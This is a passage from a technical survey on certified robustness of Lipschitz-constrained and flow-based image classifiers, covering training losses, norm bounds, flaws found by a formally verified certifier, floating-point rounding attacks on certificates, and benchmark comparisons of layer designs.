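| 0 | 0.05 | 0.23 | correct, radius 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | correct, radius 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.43 | wrong |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.56 | wrong |

With the settings in the first row, the classifier labels every image correctly but certifies none at radius 0.3. Raising either the offset or the temperature to 0.4 lowers clean accuracy to 75% and raises certified accuracy at radius 0.3 to 75%. Moving the boundary past the fourth image reduces the total loss because the loss on the other three falls by more than the loss on the fourth rises.

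### GloRo, EMMA and logit annealing

GloRo, a training method by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, makes certification part of the classification. As Brau and colleagues describe it, the network gets an extra abstention class ⊥ with the score

F_⊥ = F_j + √2·L·ε,

where j is the runner-up class. Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the classes, including ⊥. The abstention class wins whenever the margin is too small to certify the radius ε. With L = 1 and top scores of 0.90 and 0.40, F_⊥ is 0.82 for ε = 0.3 and 0.97 for ε = 0.4, so the network abstains only at the larger radius. GloRo does not fix L in advance. Since L appears in F_⊥, training can lower the loss by widening the margin or by reducing L.

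EMMA, a later loss from overlapping authors, raises the scores of the wrong classes before applying cross-entropy:

F_k + m_k for every wrong class k.

If all the m_k were equal, this would be the same as subtracting one offset from the correct class, because the probabilities depend only on differences between scores. According to Brau and colleagues, EMMA instead adjusts the offsets for each image according to its runner-up class, so that training concentrates on the closest competing class.

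The logit-annealing loss of Lai and colleagues reduces the weight of images that already have large margins. Let p be the probability of the correct class after applying an offset and a temperature t. The loss is

−t·(1 − p)^β·log p.

Prach and Lampert's loss does not include the factor (1 − p)^β. With β = 2, this factor multiplies an image's loss by 0.25 if p = 0.5 and by 0.01 if p = 0.9. Lai and colleagues designed it to replace certificate regularisation, which subtracts a multiple of the margin from the loss of every correctly classified image, even when the margin is already large.

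They justify the change with a theorem that the error rate on new data cannot be far above the average margin loss on the training set if the network has low complexity. Their bound on the complexity of an L-Lipschitz network is L/τ times the average length of the inputs, where τ is the target margin. But a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 29, so the bound is about 29 when L = τ = 1. The margin loss never exceeds 1, so the theorem gives no useful limit on the error rate at realistic margins. A simpler justification is that two images with different labels cannot both have certified radii larger than half the distance between them.

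Changing only the loss had a modest measured effect that depended on the radius. On ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, certified accuracy rose from 35.3% to 36.6% at 36/255 and from 16.9% to 18.7% at 108/255. On CIFAR-10, the larger of the two networks gained 0.4 points at 36/255, but at 108/255 it lost 0.5 points and the smaller network lost 2.0. Some loss at large radii is to be expected because the method stops rewarding large margins.

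### Keeping the constraints during training

Every update changes the weights, so the program has to restore or recompute the Lipschitz bound each time. Orthogonal parameterisations maintain the bound by construction. Orthogonality penalties only make the weights approximately orthogonal, so the program still has to measure their norms after training.

Projection moves the weights back into the allowed set after each update, as Celledoni and colleagues do with their step sizes. The simplest version for a weight matrix W is spectral normalisation, which divides W by its spectral norm. This lowers every singular value, although lowering only those above one would be enough. Sherry and colleagues warn that such corrections and the gradient steps tend to counteract each other. Making the division part of the layer may avoid this, because the gradient is then computed through the division.

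Sherry and colleagues instead let the norm grow and split the total time h of a block into

N = ⌈h·‖W‖²/2⌉

equal Euler steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. They start with 1,000 rounds of power iteration per layer, rescale the weights to norm one and set h = 1, so each block begins with a single step. After that, one round per update keeps the estimate current.

A block changes abruptly when N goes from 1 to 2. At that point h·‖W‖² = 2, so where all units have slope 1, a single step multiplies the direction W stretches most by 1 − 2 = −1, while two half-steps multiply it by (1 − 1)² = 0. The networks trained successfully despite such jumps.

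The formula puts no limit on N, but weight decay does, by adding λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. The rest of the loss is never negative, so the weights must stay bounded as long as the total loss does. This limit is loose, since a total loss of 1 with λ = 10⁻⁴ still allows the squared weights to add up to 10,000.

### Norm estimates from below and from above

Power iteration estimates ‖W‖ as the length of Wu for some unit vector u. No unit vector gives more than the true norm, so the estimate approaches it from below. Stopping early therefore underestimates the Lipschitz constant and overstates the certified radius. If the starting vector is orthogonal to the direction that W stretches most, the estimate may never converge to the true norm, although a random start makes this very unlikely.

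Convex potential layers (CPLs) are especially sensitive to this error. If the estimate is 0.1% too low, spectral normalisation produces a layer with a constant of about 1.001. In a CPL, the estimate enters the step size squared, and the step of 2 is already at the limit, so the constant can reach

2/0.999² − 1 ≈ 1.004.

The largest network of Meunier and colleagues has 135 such layers. If every layer had this error, the product bound would be about 1.7, and the certified radii could be too large by that factor. Meunier and colleagues run 100 rounds per layer before evaluation and consider this enough for convergence. The remaining error is probably tiny, but running a fixed number of rounds does not prove that it is.

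Gram iteration avoids the problem by approaching the norm from above. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) introduced it for convolutions. Starting from M₀ = W, it repeatedly computes

Mᵢ₊₁ = MᵢᵀMᵢ.

Each round squares all the singular values. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm. After n rounds this gives

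‖W‖ ≤ ‖Mₙ‖_F^(1/2ⁿ).

Squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the sum, so the bound tightens quickly. The worst case is a matrix whose singular values are all equal. With 100 singular values of 1, the bound starts at the Frobenius norm, which is 10, and falls to 3.16 after one round, 1.07 after five and 1.0006 after twelve. For any matrix with up to 512 singular values, the bound after twelve rounds overestimates the spectral norm by less than 0.08%. Programs rescale the matrix in each round to prevent overflow, and they must undo this exactly at the end, or the result may no longer be an upper bound. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) extends the method from the Frobenius norm to other matrix norms.

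Using an upper bound on the spectral norm of a CPL's weight matrix makes its step slightly too short, which is safe. Networks with expansive steps also need a lower bound on the smallest singular value of each contractive layer's weight matrix P. Power iteration on S²I − PᵀP, where S is an upper bound on ‖P‖, may overestimate the smallest singular value, but Gram iteration on the same matrix gives a valid lower bound.

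### A verified certifier and the flaws it exposed

A program can implement a correct formula incorrectly. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) presents a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check mathematically that code meets its specification. The certifier bounds the norm of every layer by Gram iteration, using exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. For the last layer, it uses the length of the difference between two rows of the weight matrix, which gives a separate constant for each pair of classes. It certifies an output if the top score exceeds every other score by more than ε times the constant for that pair.

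While developing it, Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in the published GloRo code.

One error was in the power iteration, where the code added 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length before normalising it, to avoid dividing by zero. This is harmless for ordinary weights but not for very small ones. In a toy network whose first layer had the single weight 10⁻⁵, the code returned a norm about 6% too low.

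Tobler and colleagues turned this into an attack. They trained a non-robust network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the network's function essentially unchanged. The GloRo code computed tiny Lipschitz constants for the rescaled network and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at ε = 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images.

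The code also mishandled ties. When computing F_⊥, it should have left out only the top class, but it left out every class tied for the top score. If all scores were equal, no class remained for comparison, and the code certified the output at any radius, even though such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs, and Tobler and colleagues found them for all three image models they tried. The third flaw was a rounding error that made the code compute a Lipschitz constant of zero for weights of about 10⁻³⁸.

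Correcting these problems lowers certified accuracy only slightly. On networks trained with GloRo, the verified program gave a certified accuracy of 95.40% on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and 35.95% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.141, which are 0.01 and 0.22 percentage points below the figures from the GloRo code. The verified program took 19 hours to compute the CIFAR-10 bounds. It covers only dense ReLU networks without biases, and its proof assumes that the network itself computes with exact real numbers.

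### Rounding inside the network

Computers round the result of every floating-point operation in a network. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) showed that attackers can exploit this rounding to find adversarial examples inside certified radii, even for linear classifiers, whose exact radius is known. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), Murray tested whether the verified certifier's conservative bounds are loose enough to cover rounding errors.

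Certificates do not in general remain valid in finite-precision arithmetic, although the normally trained networks showed no practical problem. With standard 32-bit numbers, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual test radii, a search found no image that refuted a certificate. With 16-bit numbers, false certificates appeared at radii up to about 0.009.

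An attacker who controls the weights can make rounding errors much larger. Murray added 10⁶ to every unit of the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and changed the output layer's biases to cancel it. In exact arithmetic this has almost no effect, and the Lipschitz bounds stay the same because they don't depend on biases. But 32-bit numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding erases the small differences that decide the class. The altered network still had 98.33% accuracy, and the verified certifier certified 9,549 test images at ε = 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found an image within that radius that the network classified differently. The same attack refuted 370 certificates on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of those issued.

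A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead adds the possible rounding errors to the required margin. The condition for classes j and k becomes

F_j − F_k > L_jk·ε + E_centre + E_ball,

where L_jk is the constant for the pair, E_centre bounds the error at the image itself, and E_ball bounds it at every input within ε. This check rejected all the known false certificates. The new program also computes the norms by Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic with a proven error bound, which cuts the computation for CIFAR-10 from 19 hours to 19.5 seconds, on a newer laptop.

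The stricter condition lowers certified accuracy by only 0.23 points on MNIST, but from 35.95% to 16.96% on CIFAR-10. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, while the margin needed for the certificate grows with the test radius ε, and CIFAR-10 images are about 207 times as long as that radius. A network with the same layout for handwritten characters, where this ratio is 35, lost less than one point. Measuring the actual rounding errors with a 64-bit run before deployment raises certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 27.52%.

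Murray's method certifies nothing with 16-bit numbers because its worst-case error bounds are too large to be useful. This does not show that 16-bit networks are fragile. The limitation matters for designs such as LipNeXt, which uses reduced precision to maintain its orthogonality constraint with less computation. Brau and colleagues point out that the validity of LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Murray's proofs cover plain chains of dense layers, so networks of residual convolutions such as CPLs would need their own error bounds.

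## Measured robustness of networks built from flows

Among the main image experiments on flow-based networks, only the one by Meunier and colleagues reports certified accuracies. The others measure how many of a trained network's predictions survive an attack, which gives an upper estimate of its robustness.

### Certified accuracy of convex potential networks

Meunier and colleagues (2022) trained networks of convex potential layers (CPLs) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, averaging each result over three runs, and compared them with networks of Cayley and skew orthogonal (SOC) layers. Their smallest network, CPL-S, has 27 CPLs, and the largest, CPL-XL, has 135. SOC-20 has 20 layers, and SOC-20+ adds the Householder activation, a normalised last layer and certificate regularisation. Meunier and colleagues took the SOC-20+ figures from its designers' paper because the code was not yet public. All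 figures are percentages of test images.

| Data | Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CPL-S | 75.6 | 62.3 | 46.9 | 32.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | CPL-XL | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cayley | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SOC-20 | 78.0 | 62.7 | 46.0 | 30.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | SOC-20+ | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | CPL-S | 44.0 | 29.9 | 19.1 | 11.0 |
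| CIFAR-100 | CPL-XL | 47.8 | 33.4 | 20.9 | 12.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cayley | 43.3 | 29.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | SOC-20 | 48.3 | 34.4 | 22.7 | 14.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | SOC-20+ | 47.8 | 34.8 | 23.7 | 15.8 |

On CIFAR-10, CPL-XL beats the Cayley network and the plain SOC network at every radius, but SOC-20+ does better than CPL-XL at the two larger radii, by 3.0 points at 108/255. On CIFAR-100, even the plain SOC network beats CPL-XL, by 0.5 points on clean images and 1.6 points at 108/255. CPLs were therefore about as good as orthogonal layers in 2022, though later 1-Lipschitz networks have exceeded all these figures.

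Making the CPL network five times as deep improved its certified robustness only slightly. CPL-XL, the deeper network, takes 163 seconds per pass through the CIFAR-10 training images, compared with 22 for CPL-S. Its accuracy on clean images is 2.9 percentage points higher, and its certified accuracy is 2.1 points higher at a perturbation size of 36/255 and 0.8 points higher at 108/255.

### Attacks on the same networks

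The usual attack in these experiments is projected gradient descent (PGD). It moves the image a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest, pulls it back to within ε of the original if it has gone further, and repeats.

CPL networks had a much larger advantage in accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack than in certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, CPL-S was over ten percentage points more accurate than a ten-layer SOC network under attack at ε = 0.8, while their certified accuracies differed by only 2.7 points at ε = 108/255 (about 0.42). On CIFAR-100, the gain under attack was about ten points at ε = 0.6.

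Meunier and colleagues suggest that the CPL certificates are too pessimistic, because CPLs, unlike orthogonal layers, may shrink distances. The true Lipschitz constant of a CPL network may therefore be well below the bound of one. If the true constant of CPL-XL were one half, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 72/255 would be 64.4% instead of 48.0%.

However, the attack results do not establish this. A network can be flat around most test images and still have a slope of one elsewhere, so its Lipschitz constant is still one. Only an analysis of the region around each image could then improve the certificates. The CPL networks were also trained using a loss with a margin parameter of 0.7, while the SOC networks used cross-entropy, so part of the gain at large ε may come from the loss. The ten-step attack may also be weaker against CPLs, because they can erase some components of the gradient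 that the attacker follows.

One could test the explanation by searching a trained CPL network for its steepest slope. A slope close to one would refute it. If a thorough search found nothing steeper than one half, the explanation would be more likely, although a certificate would still need a proof.

### Non-expansive steps against adversarial training

Sherry and colleagues compared three networks on CIFAR-10: one with non-expansive residual layers, an unconstrained residual network with about twice as many parameters, and the same unconstrained network after adversarial training. Adversarial training used seven PGD steps with ε = 0.5, so each training iteration took about eight times as much computation. The final test used 100 attack steps on each of the 10,000 test images.

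| Network | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 90.2% | 14.2% |
| Non-expansive | 84.2% | 23.4% |
| Adversarially trained | 90.1% | 30.4% |

The last column averages accuracy over all the perturbation sizes tested. These averages are low because some attacks were strong enough to make all three networks misclassify most images. The non-expansive network loses 6.0 points of clean accuracy but gains an average of 9.2 points under attack, although it was trained without attacked images.

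Sherry and colleagues argue that non-expansiveness makes a network about as insensitive to perturbations as adversarial training does. Both accuracy curves fall at nearly the same rate, and they attribute almost all of the 7.0-point gap between the averages to a 6.9-point gap in clean accuracy. But the clean accuracies, 90.1% and 84.2%, differ by only 5.9 points, and that gap must shrink at large ε, where both curves approach zero. Adversarial training therefore seems to have given some robustness beyond what its higher clean accuracy explains. It also lowered clean accuracy by only 0.1 points here, an unusually small drop.

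The attack has a weakness that more steps would not fix. It maximises cross-entropy, but the networks were trained with a hinge loss and a target margin of 0.1. When ten scores differ by only about 0.1, the softmax in cross-entropy gives each class a probability near 10%. The gradient therefore pushes up all nine wrong scores about equally, although only one has to exceed the correct score.

If the ten scores each rise with slope one along perpendicular directions in the input space, the best attack closes the gap between the correct score and the runner-up at a rate of √2, or 1.41, per unit of perturbation. The cross-entropy direction closes it at only 1.05, so it needs a perturbation 34% larger. An attack that directly maximises the runner-up's score minus the correct one does not need this larger perturbation. Since all three networks had the same target margin, the problem may affect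 each of them, and the ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages.

Ehrhardt and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 as a teaching example, using Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They trained on 30,000 images and attacked 1,000 others with 100 PGD steps, at eight perturbation sizes below one. On this easier data set, the constraint barely reduced accuracy on clean images, with both networks reaching 88% to 89%. The non-expansive network kept more of its accuracy under attack.

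### Networks with expansive steps

Celledoni and colleagues tested their alternating networks against a residual network with the same layout. The residual network's layers, x + Aᵀσ(Bx + b), use two independent matrices, so it has about twice as many parameters. The 2023 revision compares five networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: an unconstrained one, one described as "naively constrained", one with only non-expansive steps, one with the prescribed alternation, and the flexible variant, in which the sign of the second step is learned during training.

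The target margins in the hinge loss were 0.07, 0.15 and 0.3. In a 1-Lipschitz network, these correspond to certified radii of about 0.05, 0.11 and 0.21. The attack was ten-step PGD on 1,024 test images, with perturbation sizes from 0 to 1.

These results are accuracies under attack, not certified accuracies, which would require a bound on each trained network's Lipschitz constant. The paper presents the results as curves. Averaged over the tested sizes, accuracy is roughly 40% to 65% on CIFAR-10 and 20% to 40% on CIFAR-100. These averages are not comparable with those of Sherry and colleagues, who used stronger attacks.

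Celledoni and colleagues report that the networks built from flows did better under attack than the others, and that those allowing expansive steps outperformed the purely non-expansive one. This held for all three margins and both data sets. Setting the target margin too high lowered accuracy. They acknowledge that adversarial training still gives better results, although it requires new attacked images at every training step.

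An accuracy near 50% measured on 1,024 images has a margin of error of about three percentage points at the 95% level. Comparisons between the networks are somewhat more precise because all of them were tested on the same images. Small differences between two curves still mean little, especially when the attack runs for only ten steps.

It is doubtful that expansion itself caused the improvement. In the flexible network for CIFAR-10 with a margin of 0.15, almost all the steps that could have been expansive had become negative and therefore non-expansive, yet it still belonged to the group that outperformed the purely non-expansive network. Something else must explain most of its advantage, perhaps the way its layers combine several steps.

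On CIFAR-100, training did not produce this pattern of negative steps. Celledoni and colleagues take this as a sign that a harder task needs the extra freedom of expansive layers. One could test this directly by training the flexible network twice with the same layers and step limits, but forbidding positive steps in one run.

### Solvers that hide gradients

PGD can fail because a network is robust, or because the gradient leads the attacker in the wrong direction. Neural differential equations gave a clear example of the second case. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, designed a block in which two groups of variables, x and z, drive each other through a matrix W and its negative transpose:

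dz/dt = σ(Wx − γz), dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀz − γx),

where γ is a small damping factor. They replaced only the first layer of a ten-layer residual network with this block and trained it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.031, about 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

After 20 attack steps, this network still classified 62.4% of the images correctly, and its clean accuracy was 91.6%. The same residual network trained with TRADES, a leading method of adversarial training at the time, classified 45.2% correctly under attack and had a clean accuracy of 76.3%. On these figures, changing one layer gave higher accuracy than adversarial training on both clean and attacked images.

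Some results gave reason to doubt the new network's robustness. With 1,000 attack steps, it lost another 6.9 points, while the TRADES network lost only another 0.5. A network that used the stable block throughout fell from 61.6% to 24.3%. More stable blocks should not have made the network easier to attack if stability were the source of the robustness.

Huang and colleagues then varied the numerical solver, using a larger residual network around the block.

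| First layer | Solver | Clean | 20 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable block | Euler, fixed steps | 94.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Stable block | Runge–Kutta, fixed steps | 92.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Stable block | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.1 | 94.2% | 71.2% | 63.2% |
| Stable block | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.001 | 94.3% | 63.9% | 46.2% |
| Ordinary neural ODE | Euler, fixed steps | 87.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary neural ODE | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.1 | 87.4% | 42.7% | 13.1% |

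Neither the stable block nor an ordinary neural ODE had any robustness when solved with fixed steps. Both seemed robust with DOPRI5, a solver that chooses its step size separately for each input. It computes two solutions of different accuracy, estimates the error from their difference, and retries with a smaller step if the estimate exceeds a tolerance.

A solver that adapts its step size can mislead an attacker. For the field −x on the real line, over one unit of time, a single Euler step maps every x to 0, while two half-steps map it to 0.25x. If the solver accepts the single step when the two results differ by at most 0.1, and otherwise uses the half-steps, its output is 0 for all x between −0.4 and 0.4 and jumps to 0.1 just above 0.4. At x = 0.39 the gradient is zero, so PGD has no direction to follow, even though moving to 0.41 changes the output by more than 0.1.

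The jump also leaves the solver's output with no finite Lipschitz constant, because two inputs on either side of 0.4 can be arbitrarily close. This happens even though the exact flow of −x is contractive. The adaptive method of Sherry and colleagues avoids this problem by choosing the number of steps from the weights alone, so after training every input goes through the same steps.

Huang and colleagues found that two other attacks did not have this problem. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small perturbation that changes the class, and its objective is less sensitive to distorted gradients. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) uses no gradients. It estimates the slope by evaluating the network at randomly chosen nearby points, so it can detect changes that the computed gradient misses.

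An attacker could also compute perturbations on a fixed-step copy of a network and apply them to the original. If these transferred perturbations did more damage than a direct attack, the gradients used in the direct attack would be unreliable. Another check is to raise ε until the attack can replace the whole image. If accuracy still stays above chance, the attack is failing.

The CPL networks and those of Sherry and colleagues and Celledoni and colleagues take fixed steps at test time, so adaptive solvers cannot explain their results. A short attack, or one with an unsuitable loss, could still overestimate their robustness. Gradient-free attacks and attacks on the score difference would test for this. Only the CPL networks have certified accuracies, which set a lower limit on their accuracy under attack.

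### Stable equilibria, conserved energy and random noise

Huang and colleagues base their stable block on a theorem about Lyapunov stability. In its proof, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian are taken to imply that the vector of all x and z values never gets longer. They do not imply this, as a small example shows. The example has one variable of each kind, W = 1 and no damping (γ = 0), and σ has slope 1 for positive inputs and 0.1 for negative ones. A point that starts at x = 1, z = 0 is 1.37 from the origin after one unit of time and 3.16 after about five. The origin does not move, so the flow has more than tripled the distance between two trajectories. A very small γ hardly changes this, and the experiments set γ to zero.

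The equilibrium in this example is nevertheless stable, because the point circles the origin on a closed curve. The quantity φ(x) + φ(−z) is constant along that curve, where φ′ = σ and φ(0) = 0. The system is Hamiltonian, meaning that its flow conserves an energy. Conserving energy keeps this trajectory bounded and can help with training deep networks, but it does not make the flow non-expansive.

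Ehrhardt and colleagues also mention defences based on asymptotically stable equilibria. An attack on these defences only has to push an image out of the region that leads to the right equilibrium, so measurements should concentrate on images near the region's border.

Contractive Hamiltonian networks, which Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate proposed in 2022, add damping so that distances shrink. They tested the networks on handwritten digits with random noise, which is a much easier test than an adversarial attack. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.09 per pixel value moves a 32-by-32 colour image by a distance of about 5, but typically by only about 0.09 in any one fixed direction. An adversarial perturbation of length 0.1 moves the image about that far in the worst direction, because its full length lies in that direction.

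In later work, Zakwan and colleagues trained convolutional neural ODEs with a penalty that promotes contractivity. They tested the networks on noisy and adversarial images and reported good classification performance. Because the penalty does not guarantee contractivity, each trained network needs its own bound before anyone can certify its predictions.

### Controlling expansion in neural differential equations

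Other recent experiments limit how much a flow may expand distances but do not require it to shrink them. De Marinis and colleagues look for the smallest change to the weights that brings the one-sided Lipschitz constant down to a chosen value, and repeat this correction during training. On standard image data sets, the resulting classifiers were more robust to attacks than the same classifiers with ordinary training.

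*Approximation properties of neural ODEs* tests such corrected networks with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). This attack takes a single step, changing every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient at that pixel. Because it does not recompute the gradient along the way, high accuracy under FGSM is weak evidence of robustness. PGD with many steps would be a better test.

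The robustness of these networks can also be certified. If the linear maps before and after the flow have norm one, and the flow runs for one unit of time with one-sided constant δ, the certified radius is at least the margin divided by √2·e^δ. Setting δ = 0 gives the usual formula for a 1-Lipschitz network. At δ = 2, the same margin gives a radius 7.4 times smaller. Certified accuracies at several values of δ would show whether the margins grow enough to offset the extra expansion. The certificate must also account for the solver's error.

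*Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) controls expansion around individual images. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent at an input is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the flow stretches a tiny perturbation there, divided by the running time. The linear field whose matrix has rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1) has a one-sided constant of 4, but its exponent after one unit of time is only 1.3.

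The paper predicts large exponents near decision boundaries, where the flow pushes images of different classes apart, and trains networks to keep the exponents small. But each exponent describes only how much the flow stretches infinitesimal perturbations of one input. The stretching may be much stronger a short distance away, so a small exponent at every training image does not certify robustness within any radius.

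Rescaling can lower every exponent, just as it can lower the Lipschitz constant, without changing the predictions or the adversarial examples. Lowering the exponents therefore improves robustness only if the margins do not shrink by the same factor. Measuring any improvement requires strong attacks or a bound that holds throughout a region around each image.

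## Comparison with other certified and empirical defences

Published results for 1-Lipschitz layers are hard to compare because each new layer is usually tested with a different network size, loss function and training time. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) removed most of these differences by putting seven kinds of layer into the same convolutional network and training each version for the same time.

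### Seven layers with equal training time

The seven were the convex potential layer (CPL), its generalisation SLL, the rescaled layer AOL, and the orthogonal layers BCOP, Cayley, SOC and LOT. Prach and colleagues trained each network for 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 GPU, so networks with slower layers made fewer passes through the training images. The networks came in four sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters. For each combination of layer, size and data set, they tried 16 random settings of the learning rate and weight decay (12 on Imagenette) and kept the one with the highest certified accuracy at 36/255 on held-out images.

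The comparison covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64 images, and Imagenette, which has ten easily distinguished classes of larger photographs. The table gives the percentage certified accuracy at 36/255 after 24 hours for the best size of each layer. The last column shows how many passes through the CIFAR images a medium-sized network completed in two hours.

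| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette | Passes in 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 66.3 | 34.9 | 21.2 | 78.4 | 201 |
| CPL | 65.2 | 33.2 | 20.3 | 82.4 | 522 |
| LOT | 64.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | – | 11 |
| SLL | 62.8 | 30.5 | 18.8 | 78.0 | 353 |
| AOL | 61.5 | 31.4 | 21.0 | 79.9 | 367 |
| BCOP | 61.5 | 31.2 | 17.2 | 80.1 | 94 |
| Cayley | 61.1 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 75.8 | 70 |

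CPL came second on both CIFAR data sets, fourth on Tiny ImageNet and first on Imagenette. With two hours of training it led on both CIFAR data sets, but SOC had overtaken it by ten hours. CPL was also the fastest layer to train at this size. It performs two convolutions that share their weights, and training took only slightly longer than with ordinary convolutions, while SOC took about three times as long as an ordinary convolution. LOT needed so much memory that its largest network did not fit on an 80-gigabyte processor. For making predictions, AOL and BCOP need less computation than CPL, because each layer runs a single ordinary convolution once its kernel has been computed. Weighing accuracy, time and memory, Prach and colleagues recommend CPL, or SOC where computing power is plentiful.

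The paper gives one figure per setting, without the spread over repeated runs, so a gap of 1.1 points between SOC and CPL on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that one is better than the other. CPL was also numerically fragile, and the small CPL network broke down on CIFAR-100 in both the 10-hour and the 24-hour run, ending with 1% accuracy. Prach and colleagues put a MaxMin activation after each CPL because this worked better in preliminary runs, so the CPL networks were not pure chains of gradient steps. The comparison therefore supports CPL as a component but is less informative about networks made only of flows.

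The training recipe strongly affected certified accuracy. A CPL network with 25 million parameters reached 65.1% on CIFAR-10 here, slightly more than the 64.4% that Meunier and colleagues reported for CPL-XL, which has 236 million parameters.

In their technical appendix (2024), Prach and colleagues suggest that a layer does well if it can easily represent the identity map. CPL, SLL and SOC can do this, AOL and LOT at least start training close to the identity, and BCOP and Cayley do neither. The researchers reason that alternating MaxMin with layers far from the identity makes the outputs for different images more alike, which leaves small margins. The ranking only partly fits this explanation, since SLL finished behind LOT on all three data sets where both have results. The experiments count against the suspicion that layers which may shrink distances lose too much of the training signal,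 because CPL is such a layer and beat three of the four orthogonal ones on CIFAR-10.

### BRONet and LipNeXt

Two later designs have raised the scores. BRONet, by Lai and colleagues, combines block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layers with the logit-annealing loss. Its layout comes from LiResNet, an earlier network that keeps its Lipschitz constant down through a penalty in the loss. LipNeXt, by Hu and colleagues, consists of orthogonal matrices and pixel shifts. These are their results without extra training images, in per cent:

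| Data | Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 53.3 | 41.3 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
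| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | BRONet | 75 million | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | LipNeXt | 64 million | 42.5 | 32.0 | 21.8 | 15.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

LipNeXt appears to have the best results among Lipschitz networks on most of these tests. Both designs rely on orthogonal layers rather than gradient descent steps on a potential.

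Gradient-flow layers have kept one advantage, at larger radii on CIFAR-10. The largest SLL network has a certified accuracy of 47.1% at 108/255, higher than either LipNeXt. Hu and colleagues name AOL, with 49.0%, as the only exception to their lead, but the SLL result in the same table is another. Both older networks, though, have clean accuracies below 74%. On Tiny ImageNet, however, an SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters reached a certified accuracy of 23.2% at 36/255, compared with 32.0% for a LipNeXt with 64 million.

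Much of LipNeXt's lead on ImageNet comes from its size, since it has more than twenty times as many parameters as BRONet. Its layers make training at that size practical. A LipNeXt with a billion parameters takes 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet. BRONet's Fourier transforms require complex numbers, which current software handles only at higher precision, while LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers. In a test on 400 of the ImageNet classes, quadrupling the width of a LipNeXt raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth stopped helping at around 64 layers.

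### Gains from the layer and gains from the data

Lai and colleagues isolated the effect of the layer by testing seven kinds in the same LiResNet layout, with the same loss and training images. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% for LOT to 78.3% for BRO. SLL, the one gradient-flow layer in the test, reached 76.8%, 1.5 points behind BRO, and trailed it by the same margin on CIFAR-100. The comparison slightly favours layers that need less memory, because memory limits restricted Cayley to six layers and LOT to two. CPL was not tested, but it had beaten SLL on all four data sets in the equal-time comparison, so it might well have come closer to BRO.

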